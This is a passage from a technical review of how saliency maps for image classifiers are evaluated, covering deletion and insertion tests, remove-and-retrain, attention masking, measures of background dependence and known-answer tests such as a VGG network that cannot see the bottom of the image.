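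For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues replaced pixels with a constant value, because blurring a small region hardly affects a good classifier, which can infer the missing detail from the surroundings. For insertion, they started from a blurred image, because restoring pixels on a constant canvas can create false evidence. If the restored region happens to be oval, for example, the classifier may return "balloon". On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, RISE did better than Grad-CAM on both tests, with a deletion score of 0.108 versus 0.123 and an insertion score of 0.727 versus 0.677. The comparison did not include a random pixel order, so it doesn't show how much better either map is than chance.

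The two tests also favour different maps. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), maps that sharply pick out a few important regions score better at deletion, while more spread-out maps that include secondary evidence score better at insertion. For example, *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) presents a method that searches for pixels sufficient for the prediction, so it need not mark every object when a photograph contains several of the same class. If one dog out of three is enough for the prediction "dog", a map of that dog can do well at insertion, but deleting that dog leaves two others, and the probability may hardly change.

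### Damage to the image

A photograph with a large part blanked out is unlike ordinary training images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured the effect of this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images with the average colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification was therefore still present, and the original network failed largely because it had not been trained on such images.

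In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found that blacking out square patches of an image shifted a ResNet-50's predictions towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The pattern of black squares was itself influencing the predictions. Once a quarter of the image was black, the predictions had little to do with what remained.

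A deletion test on the ResNet-50 used four sets of LIME explanations: one for the network itself, one for a copy trained from a different random start, one for a vision transformer, and one that was random. Removing the pixels highlighted by each set changed the predictions at about the same rate, so the test could not distinguish explanations of the right network from random ones.

### Retraining after removal

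Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to test whether accuracy falls because the removed pixels held information or because the altered images look unlike the ones the network was trained on. For each saliency method, the evaluator computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The new network was trained on images with pixels replaced in the same way, so a fall in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels were informative.

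The first test of ROAR (remove and retrain) used artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, and a ranking that put the useless inputs highest. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as inputs were removed, which made this worst possible ranking look good. When the model was retrained, accuracy did not fall until all 12 useless inputs were gone.

On three large image datasets, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random choice of pixels and no better than an edge detector. Two methods that combine gradients from noisy copies of the image did far better than random. One averages the squared gradients, and the other, VarGrad, takes the variance of the gradients.

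ROAR tests a new network, so it does not show whether a map explains a particular correct prediction by the original one. For the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag, a faithful map marks the tag, and ROAR removes the tag from the photographs. The new classifier can learn to recognise the horse instead, so its accuracy may hardly fall even though the map correctly showed what the old classifier used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged both the change of network and the problem of redundant evidence. ROAR also scores a method over a whole dataset, so it cannot check a single map.

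The shape of the removed region also affects the score. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred saliency maps without using the network or the image. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. On bird photographs, accuracy was 61.95% after removing 90% of the pixels at random, but 5.33% after removing a single random rectangle of the same area. Removing scattered pixels leaves most of the picture recognisable, while removing a rectangle can take away the whole bird.

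Removing scattered random pixels is therefore too weak a control for a smooth map such as Grad-CAM's. A fairer control is to remove a region of the same shape elsewhere in the image, which the evaluator can select by shifting or mirroring the map.

### Holes that reveal the class

The removed region can also reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, illustrate this with a classifier that reports whether an object is on the left or the right of the image. A good map marks the object, so the evaluator blanks out that side. A network retrained on these images can then infer the class from which side is blank. Its accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score.

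The leak is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the positions of the removed pixels in CIFAR-10 images. It reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one version of Integrated Gradients, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

A network that has not been retrained can also respond to the shape of the mask. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues took a picture of a bird to which a network gave a probability of at most 0.00001 for "frog". They searched for a mask that would raise this probability by keeping some pixels and turning the rest grey. When an insertion test added pixels in the order given by the mask, "frog" scored 0.71, although every inserted pixel came from the bird picture.

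Rong and colleagues reduced the leak by making the holes harder to see. Their method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

Where neighbours are missing too, the software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together, then adds a little noise.

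The neighbour fill made the results much more consistent. An evaluator can remove either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring pixels first, and a good method should do well both ways. With a constant fill and retraining, the two orders' rankings of eight saliency methods had a correlation of −0.01. With the neighbour fill, the correlation rose to 0.61. Retraining also became almost unnecessary, since the rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders. Scoring one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 for ROAR.

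ROAD can be run on the original network, so it is much more relevant than ROAR to a particular prediction. But smooth maps still have an advantage. Song and colleagues found that blurring maps improved their ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons. ROAD also fills a large hole with a smooth patch, which may still be an unusual input for the network.

### Attention masking

A vision transformer can do without a fill, because it can leave some of the patches out. *Cloak* (2026), a paper on robot control, gives the calculation. It adds a matrix $B$ to the attention scores before the softmax:

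$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + B\right)V, \qquad B_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if patch } j \text{ is removed} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$V$ holds the content that the tokens pass on. The softmax turns minus infinity into a weight of zero, so no token receives content from a removed patch, and the remaining weights still add up to one. The masking must apply in every layer, because if it began halfway through the network, other tokens would already contain content from the patch.

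Jain and colleagues got the same effect by dropping the tokens. Their vision transformer usually kept its prediction or moved to a related class, even with large parts of the image missing. The deletion test now worked as it should. Removing the parts highlighted by the transformer's own LIME explanations changed its predictions fastest, while removing those highlighted by random explanations or by the ResNet's had little effect. Retraining the transformer on images with missing patches barely changed its behaviour, so evaluators can test the original model.

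Attention masking removes whole patches, so it can't test finer detail, and it doesn't work for CNNs. The remaining tokens also encode their positions, so the shape of the gap could still influence the prediction.

### A test on breast MRI

Poolpol and colleagues compared attention masking to three fills on one model. They used 1,022 MRI scans, each of one breast, labeled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". The model was a vision transformer that processes a scan slice by slice and then combines the slices. They trained it on 792 scans and kept 116 for testing, with no patient in both groups.

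For each test scan, they removed patches in steps of 5% and recorded the model's confidence. They removed patches either by replacing them with black, white or the lowest intensity in the scan, or by attention masking. The black and white values lay well outside the range of real scans. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, averaged over the three classes, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout is a version of attention rollout that uses gradients to make the map depend on the class.

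| Order of removal | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM barely beat the random order, and their 95% confidence intervals overlapped. HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, both methods did clearly better than random. Grad-CAM also scored highest on the insertion test with attention masking, at 0.637 compared with 0.505 for the random order.

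Grad-CAM's score hardly changed between the four columns, but the random score varied from 0.355 to 0.512 because black patches greatly reduced the model's confidence wherever they were placed. An evaluator who had left out the random order would therefore have missed the problem.

Some of Grad-CAM's advantage came from explaining a particular class. When Poolpol and colleagues combined its maps for all three classes into one, its deletion score with attention masking rose to 0.475, not far below random.

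The model was only 57% accurate. Poolpol and colleagues argue that this doesn't undermine the test, because faithfulness concerns what the model learned, not how well it learned the task. This follows from the definition of faithfulness, since a map can correctly show the reasons for a wrong answer. But they also say a stronger model might produce a different ranking of methods. Their averages include both correct and incorrect predictions, so they don't show how faithful the maps were for the correct ones.

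### Confident predictions

Keeping only correct predictions creates a further difficulty, because many of them are so confident that the probability barely responds to lost evidence. With two classes, the probability depends only on the lead $d$ of the predicted class's logit over the other:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

A lead of 10 gives a probability of 0.99995. If removing some pixels halves the lead to 5, the probability falls only to 0.993. The table shows how an invented prediction changes as the evaluator removes the first 30% of the pixels.

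| Pixels removed (invented example) | Lead, map order | Probability, map order | Lead, random order | Probability, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0.99995 | 10 | 0.99995 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.993 | 9 | 0.9999 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.982 | 8 | 0.9997 |
| 30% | 3 | 0.953 | 7 | 0.9991 |
| Average under the curve | 5.2 | 0.984 | 8.5 | 0.9997 |

The map looks almost useless when measured by probability, but its highlighted pixels are much more important than randomly chosen ones when measured by logits. Evaluators should therefore report the logit lead alongside the probability. With more than two classes, they can use the lead over the runner-up. The predicted class's logit alone is not enough, because removing pixels may lower all the logits by the same amount and leave the probabilities unchanged.

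Taking the logarithm of the probability does not solve this. Gong and colleagues scored their maps by log-likelihood, rescaled so that the blank image and the original were the ends of the scale. This makes outputs of different likelihood easier to compare, but the curve stays flat at the confident end, since the logarithm of 0.99995 is about −0.00005 and that of 0.993 is about −0.007.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) notes that deletion and insertion curves are not directly comparable between models whose probabilities are calibrated differently, so it normalises the areas under the curves.

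### How far the scores agree

Tomsett and colleagues examined how reliable these tests are. They trained a CNN on CIFAR-10 and evaluated four saliency methods and an edge detector on all 10,000 test pictures. The ranking of the methods depended on whether they replaced pixels with the average colour or with random colours. It also reversed when they removed the lowest-scoring pixels first instead of the highest. The edge detector then ranked among the best, because it gives low scores to large areas of plain colour, and replacing those with the average colour removes little information.

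They also asked whether a score ranks the methods in the same order on every picture. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic from psychological testing, measures this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the pictures' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. The method that ranks best on average may therefore not rank best for a particular picture.

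Two of the methods give negative scores to pixels that count against the predicted class. Removing those pixels first should raise the probability of that class, but these methods did worse than random on the full set of pictures. They did better than random on 1,600 pictures that the CNN classified less confidently. A likely reason is that the CNN classified 59% of the full set with a confidence of about 0.99 or more, which left the probability almost no room to rise.

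In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues looked for the same kind of failure by ranking nine real saliency methods together with three dummy maps (a random map, an edge map and a blurred spot in the centre). None of the six faithfulness scores they tried consistently ranked the dummies last across two datasets and two networks.

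The choice of fill mattered here too. When individual pixels were removed, the rankings from two different fills sometimes had a correlation below 0.2. Removing whole patches gave much more consistent rankings, with correlations above 0.85, but this test still ranked the random map highly on a ResNet-50. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) makes the point this example supports, that consistent results are necessary but not sufficient for a test to be valid.

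These findings come mostly from CNNs and simple fills, where damage is worst, so they don't show that attention masking is equally unreliable. Recent papers still use deletion and insertion, but more cautiously. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports both as a complement to localisation scores and calls them imperfect because they use inputs unlike those the model was trained on. Akter (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, treats them as complementary evidence that depends on the fill, the regions and the order of removal.

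### What a good score supports

A saliency map that passes this test supports only the claim that, with the fill used, removing pixels in the map's order lowers this model's score for this class faster than removing regions of the same shape elsewhere. The claim is stronger if it holds for several fills and for both logits and probabilities. It applies to a single prediction only if the evaluator ran the test on that image.

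A map can pass this test even if some of its highlighted pixels don't matter, because a few important ones can produce most of the fall in the prediction score. A map that passes may also be incomplete, because the model may use evidence that the map ranks low.

A good score is weaker evidence when the method was designed to achieve it. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that directly optimises the difference between the insertion and deletion areas, so a high score on that measure is expected. The paper evaluates its maps with two ways of altering the image because earlier work had found that deletion and insertion scores can be sensitive to this choice.

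To check methods that search for a mask in this way, Gupta and colleagues propose also making maps for classes to which the model assigns a low probability and running the insertion test on them. For a photograph of a desk with a computer, the model gave "desktop computer" a probability of 0.13. One version of their own method produced a map with an insertion score of 0.29 for that class, more than twice the model's probability, while a version designed to produce smoother masks scored 0.15. If a method can produce high-scoring maps for improbable classes, a high score for the predicted class provides less support for that prediction.

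A correct map can fail this test. The model may have a second source of evidence, the probability may be too close to 1 to change much, or the damage from removing pixels may hide the difference between the map and a random region. The evaluator can check for these problems by adding an insertion test, reporting logits and changing the fill. If the map still does no better than a random region of the same shape, there is little reason to believe that it shows what the model used.

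## How can dependence on the background be measured without a saliency map?

The most direct way is to change either the background or the object, keep the other fixed, and record how the class score changes. These experiments need a box or an outline to locate the object, but no saliency map, so errors in the saliency method cannot affect the result. The share of saliency inside a box depends on both the model's reliance on the background and the method's errors, so measuring that reliance separately makes it possible to judge the method. The same measurement can be used to check models like that of Gong and colleagues, whose training rewarded saliency inside the box.

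### What saliency scores cannot guarantee

There is also a mathematical reason not to infer reliance from the map alone. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some widely used methods cannot guarantee better than random guessing on questions such as whether a model responds to a watermark. Their theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and are also linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. Linearity applies to models that are a sum of separate functions, one per feature, and requires each feature's score to depend only on its own function. For such a model, only one score is possible for feature $j$:

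$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - f_j(x'_j)$$

Here $x_j$ is the feature's value in the image and $x'_j$ its value in the reference. The score depends on the function at these two points, and the function can take any values between them. In the invented example below, a watermark has brightness 1 in the image and 0 in the reference.

| How the output changes as the watermark brightens from 0 to 1 (invented example) | Score | Effect of dimming the watermark slightly |
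|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0 to 1 by half brightness, then stays flat | 1 | None |
| Stays at 0 until half brightness, then rises to 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| Falls from 1 to 0 by half brightness, then rises to 1 | 0 | Output falls |

A score of 1 is therefore compatible with no response to a small change, and a score of 0 with a strong one.

The theorem extends this to any two behaviours that someone might want to tell apart from the scores alone, such as "no response" and "a response of at least $\varepsilon$" when the feature changes by up to $\delta$. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a response that exists, and specificity is the probability of correctly finding none. Both refer to the model on which the procedure does worst. Then

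$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip already achieves 0.5 for each. A procedure with a sensitivity of 90% can have a specificity of at most 10%.

The theorem requires the reference to lie at least partly outside the range of changes in question. It also requires the set of possible models to be rich enough to combine the behaviour within that range with simple piecewise linear functions outside it, a condition that ordinary ReLU networks meet. The theorem rules out a guarantee for all such models, but a map of a particular network may still be right. It does not cover the plain gradient, which is reliable for sufficiently small changes. It also does not cover replacing the watermark with the reference itself, and the scores in the table correctly predict the effect of that replacement.

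Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten CNNs on each of three sets of small images and used saliency scores to guess which pixels the output was most sensitive to. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were about as accurate as random guessing, but so were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME. Identifying single pixels is harder than identifying whole regions, so these results are weaker evidence about backgrounds.

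Their advice is to define the question exactly and answer it by running the model on altered inputs. Suppose the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the feature. A test that tries $n$ random values then never reports a response that isn't there, and its sensitivity is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. Varying ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 runs. Searching every possible change to a background is therefore infeasible, but testing a few chosen replacements takes little computation.

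### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues built a set of images with replaced backgrounds, called ImageNet-9. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Some of the new backgrounds came from images of the same class and others from images of a random class. Cutting and pasting damages both sets alike, so the difference in a model's accuracy between them, called the background gap, measures the effect of the background's class.

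| ResNet-50 | Original image | Background from the same class | Background from a random class | Background gap | Background alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points | 17.8% |
| Trained on the nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points | 43.6% |

Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. For the network trained on ImageNet, random backgrounds reduced accuracy by 19.9 points, but backgrounds from the same class also reduced it by 13.9 points. The difference of 6.0 points is the effect of the background's class, which an evaluator would have overestimated more than threefold without the same-class control.

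The gap is an average, and particular backgrounds can have much larger effects. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier return the background's class. They also estimated that classifiers trained on ImageNet-9 needed the background for about 35% of the images, which the classifiers got right in the original but wrong when the object was on a random background. That estimate has no same-class control, so some of the 35% may come from damage to the image.

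Newer models still depend on backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models, including CLIP. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with generated content that matched the surroundings (inpainting), and pasted in objects from other classes. They measured the distance between two classes by how differently ten trained classifiers represented them. Every model became less accurate as the object's class became more distant from the background's original class, with accuracy falling by about 9 to 19 percentage points from the nearest classes to the farthest. The trend held after they controlled for the object's size and position, though a minority of backgrounds, more often human environments than nature scenes, showed the opposite trend. Given only the inpainted backgrounds, six representative models predicted the missing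 object's class 13.3% of the time on average, out of 1,000 possible classes.

A model may have detected the object even if it gives a wrong answer on a strange background. In one vision transformer, Bersch and colleagues found errors where many patches still supported the object's class, and in 98.7% of these errors that class had one of the five highest scores. Recording the logits as well as the prediction would reveal such near misses.

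### Adding noise to one region

Noise makes it possible to test the two regions without cutting anything out. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, collected RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes with an outline of each object. They added random noise to the object and to the background separately, at seven strengths. With $a_{fg}$ for the accuracy under noise on the object, $a_{bg}$ for the accuracy under noise on the background and $\bar a$ for the mean of the two, they defined the relative foreground sensitivity as

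$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}$$

A positive RFS means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background. The denominator is the largest gap possible at the model's average accuracy, so the score can be compared between models that differ in how well they withstand noise. For example, if one model has an accuracy of 50% with noise on the object and 80% with noise on the background, and a model less affected by noise has 90% and 96%, both have an RFS of 0.43.

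For a single image, the score can be computed from the probability of the true class instead of accuracy. This score can be misleading when predictions are confident. For example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 under the two kinds of noise give a score of 0.82, even though neither kind had much effect.

On average, the models were more sensitive to noise on the object than on the background, but for ships the reverse was often true. ResNets trained to withstand small deliberate changes to their inputs had the lowest RFS. But the overlap between Grad-CAM maps and the object outlines was similar across models, so an evaluator comparing only the maps would have missed these differences.

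Noise leaves some information in place. A model that relies on the blue of the sea may withstand noise that would ruin a fine texture, so a small effect doesn't rule out reliance on that region.

### Small objects with strong background cues

For some classes, the background matters a lot. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) found that light noise on the other keys of a keyboard lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on the class "space bar" by 46.15%. *Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) then collected object outlines for 15 such classes, including skis, hockey pucks and snorkels. It selected classes for which one network's five most important features all corresponded to something other than the object.

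Each object was removed in three ways: greying out its pixels, greying out its bounding box, and covering the box with a neighbouring piece of the image. With each method, a vision transformer still predicted the missing object's class for more than half of the images. RFS was often negative, which means noise on the background often did more harm than noise on the object.

The Hard ImageNet objects were smaller and less central than those in RIVAL10. *Corner Cases* (2025) likewise reports that background cues on ImageNet tend to be stronger where the object is smaller or farther from the centre. This complicates scoring saliency maps against boxes, because small boxes away from the centre have the lowest chance level, but on those images the model is also more likely to rely on something outside the box.

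Vision-language models show a similar dependence. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) asked five of them whether an object was present in real photographs. A detector had ranked the photographs by how clearly they showed a related cue, such as a road for a fire hydrant. On Hard ImageNet, Qwen3.5-9B (February 2026) recognised 98.0% of the objects when the cue was present and 88.2% when it was absent. GPT-4o-mini recognised 95.0% and 82.4%. These figures use the cue with the largest gap for each class, so the gap for a typical cue would be smaller. The photographs without the cue may also have been harder in other ways.

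In a further test, Hosseini and colleagues dropped the tokens that covered the object. Qwen2-VL, an earlier model, still reported the object in 50.2% of the images with strong cues and 37.2% of those without, compared with 6.6% of blank images.

### Object-specific reliance

Filling in an object can lower the score simply because it damages the image. To correct for this, Jaheen's audit of mammography classifiers subtracted the average effect of filling in regions of the same shape elsewhere. Jaheen called the result lesion-specific reliance, and the same calculation for any object gives its object-specific reliance:

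$$R = \big[f(x) - f(x_O)\big] - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[f(x) - f(x_k)\big]$$

Here $x_O$ is the image with the object filled in and $x_k$ is the image with the $k$-th comparison region filled in. In an invented example, the original logit is 9, filling in the object lowers it to 4, and filling in three background regions one at a time lowers it to 8.5, 8.0 and 8.7. The object's drop is 5 and the average comparison drop is 0.6, so $R$ is 4.4.

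Jaheen filled in each lesion and a 5 mm margin from the surrounding tissue, and used up to five comparison regions. On the calibrated logit, lesion-specific reliance was 0.34 lower in dense breasts than in others, and 0.24 lower after adjustment for differences such as lesion type and size. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference was 0.02 to 0.46, so its size is uncertain. Saliency maps also located lesions less well in dense breasts, and the lower reliance suggests that the classifiers were partly responsible.

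A positive $R$ means that the object matters more than a piece of background of the same size, but not necessarily more than the whole background. If the object in the example covers a tenth of the image, the background is equal in area to nine such pieces. If each contributes 0.6 and their effects add up, the whole background would contribute 5.4, slightly more than the object's 5. The method also needs room for the comparison regions, so it doesn't suit an object that fills most of the picture.

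### When one cue can replace the other

Removing one region at a time can mislead even if the fill is perfect. In the invented classifiers below, the object and the background each provide a cue worth 10 when present and 0 when absent.

| Score (invented example) | Intact | No object | No background | Neither | Shapley value of each cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of the two cues | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
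| Smaller of the two cues | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Average of the two cues | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Always 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If the score is the larger of the object and background cues, removing either changes nothing, because the other is still there. An evaluator who removed only one region would conclude that the model relied on the other. If the score is the smaller of the two cues, removing either destroys it, and the same evaluator would conclude that the model relied entirely on the region they removed.

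The Shapley value averages a cue's contribution over every order in which the cues could be added. With two cues there are two orders. Writing $f_{OB}$ for the intact score, $f_B$ for the score without the object, $f_O$ for the score without the background and $f_\varnothing$ for the score with neither, the object's value is

$$\phi_O = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(f_O - f_\varnothing) + (f_{OB} - f_B)\big]$$

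With the larger-cue rule, the object contributes 10 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. With the smaller-cue rule, these contributions are reversed. The object's average contribution is 5 under both rules, half of the total, so Shapley values cannot distinguish a model that needs both cues from one for which either cue is enough. This limitation comes from giving each region a single number. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related impossibility for scores of single features, even in very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

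Keeping all four measurements preserves the distinction. The interaction summarises them:

$$I = f_{OB} - f_O - f_B + f_\varnothing$$

It is −10 for the larger cue, 10 for the smaller and 0 for the average. A negative value means that the cues can substitute for each other, and a positive one means that they work better together. The measurement with neither cue is easy to leave out, but it is the only one that distinguishes the first classifier in the table from the last, which ignores the image.

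In real results, the effect of removing the object usually depends on whether the background is present. Suppose the score is 9 for the intact image, 7 without the object, 6 without the background and 1 without either. Removing the object then lowers the score by 2 points when the background is present and by 5 when it is absent, so the interaction is 2 − 5 = −3. The background partly makes up for the missing object, so the evaluator should report both drops.

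ImageNet-9 shows how incomplete measurements can hide such cases. In its image-by-image analysis, the background counts as irrelevant whenever the model correctly classifies both the original image and its object on a random background, even if the background alone would have been enough to identify the class.

Hosseini and colleagues' COCO results include all four measurements, although from different photographs. The table gives the percentage of answers that reported the object.

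| Model | Object and cue | Object only | Cue only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

For Qwen3.5-9B, the object adds 86 to 90 points and the cue adds 7 to 11. For GPT-4o-mini, the cue adds 20 points when the object is present and 10 when it is absent. Both models therefore rely mostly on the object and to a lesser extent on the cue. The comparison is approximate because Hosseini and colleagues chose the strongest cue separately for photographs with and without the object.

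### What removal leaves behind

When an evaluator removes part of an image, traces of it can remain, or the fill can introduce new evidence. Xiao and colleagues avoided inpainting with neural networks because the network might learn to fill a hole in a flower with an insect. Bersch and colleagues found that automatic inpainting often left parts of the object behind or repeated textures, so they selected each region by hand and inspected every result.

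Image generators have since made edits much more convincing. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, used Nano Banana 2 to remove single objects from 307 photographs and measured how much the descriptions by 19 vision-language models changed. The method needs no access to a model's internals, so it also works on commercial models. Fourteen people checked that the objects were gone, but that check cannot show whether the content that replaced them contains a new cue, so the measurement should be repeated with a different fill.

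Large objects are hardest to remove, because little context remains to guide the fill. Wen and colleagues discarded objects that covered more than 30% of the image. *TAG* (2026), a paper on robot control, treats marked areas larger than 15% of a video frame as likely detection errors and warns that filling them would produce hallucinated content. Many ImageNet objects exceed both limits.

Shadows and reflections are another difficulty, since an outline of a dog usually excludes the dog's shadow. Expanding the outline covers more of these traces but also removes some of the background. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the edit removed a television along with a pink LED light, so any change in the description could be due to either.

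Greying out the pixels within an object's outline leaves a silhouette that may reveal the class. Removing a box around the object hides the silhouette but can still reveal the object's size. When Xiao and colleagues removed the object's box from images, a model trained only on cut-out objects was still right about 23% of the time, twice the chance level. A box also contains some background, so removing it exaggerates the effect of the object, and keeping it while replacing everything else understates the effect of the background. The Hard ImageNet result is more convincing because it held for outlines, greyed boxes and covered boxes.

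Unedited photographs avoid these problems. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) collects real images that show a background cue without the object, such as a bird feeder without a bird, and tests whether classifiers still give the object's class a high probability. Such cues heavily influenced all the models trained only on the standard ImageNet training set. These photographs show how a classifier responds to a cue in general, but checking whether it used the cue in a particular image still requires editing that image.

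## How do saliency methods do when the right answer is known by construction?

Most widely used saliency methods fail at least one known-answer test. In such a test, the evaluator builds the model or the dataset so that the regions the model can or must use are known. These tests don't need bounding boxes as a proxy for the model's evidence or fill values to replace missing pixels. But the model and the images are artificial, so the results may not carry over to natural photographs.

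### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov and colleagues started from VGG-16, a CNN whose last feature maps feed into dense layers with a separate weight for every cell. They fixed the weights from the bottom nine of each map's 14 rows at zero and trained the network on ImageNet. Cells in the top five rows also respond to pixels some way below them, so only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows (24% of the image) had no effect on the output. The network still classified 66.5% of the validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the zeroed weights.

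The test images each contained two animals of the same class, one in the visible part and one mostly in the invisible part. One set of 100 joined strips of two photographs, and another 100 came from an image generator. For each map $M$, the researchers computed

$$\mu = \frac{\lVert M_{\text{unseen}} \rVert_2}{\lVert M \rVert_2}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared scores. A faithful map scores 0. Because of the square root, a uniform map scores $\sqrt{54/224}$, or about 49%, and not 24%.

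| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| EigenCAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Uniform map (calculated) | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A ratio of 22.7% means Grad-CAM's scores in the invisible strip were typically about 40% as high as elsewhere. That is much better than a uniform map, but a viewer would still see a faint second animal marked as evidence. EigenCAM, which extracts the main pattern in the feature maps without using the class, did slightly worse than a uniform map.

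HiResCAM's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the test penalises saliency in the wrong place but not missing saliency. An entirely blank map would also score perfectly. HiResCAM's maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although the network was cut off from only 24%. Pixels in the 37% that was blank but not cut off could affect the output, and HiResCAM could never mark them.

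### Why Grad-CAM marks the unseen part

The fault comes from Grad-CAM's use of one weight for each feature map. Let $U$ be the set of cells that the dense layers can see. The gradient is zero at every other cell, so the weight of feature map $k$ is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{(i,j)\in U}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Grad-CAM then applies this weight everywhere, including at a cell $v$ outside $U$:

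$$M(v) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_v\Big)$$

Changing $A^k_v$ doesn't affect the logit, but the score is still positive whenever the weighted sum is positive. In an invented example, a feature map that responds to fur has the values 3 and 0 at two visible cells and the same values at two invisible cells. The gradient is 2 at each visible cell and 0 at each invisible cell, so Grad-CAM's weight, the mean gradient, is 1. Grad-CAM scores both cells with fur 3, while HiResCAM scores the visible one 6 and the invisible one 0. A second animal of the same class is especially likely to cause this error because it activates the same feature maps as the first.

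Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that the error doesn't depend on training. They considered a network with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one linear layer, with random weights and the lower half cut off. With $N$ filters, where $N$ is above 20, the expected Grad-CAM score of any cell satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[M_{ij}] \ge \frac{N-20}{\sqrt{N}}\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m_{ij}\rVert_2$$

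Here $m_{ij}$ is the patch of pixels that the cell responds to, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the weights, and the feature maps are $h$ by $w$ before pooling and $h'$ by $w'$ after it. The bound is positive wherever the patch isn't black. With random weights, the sum inside the ReLU is as likely to be negative as positive, but the ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the average is positive. The proof covers only untrained networks, but the VGG experiment shows that the error persists after training.

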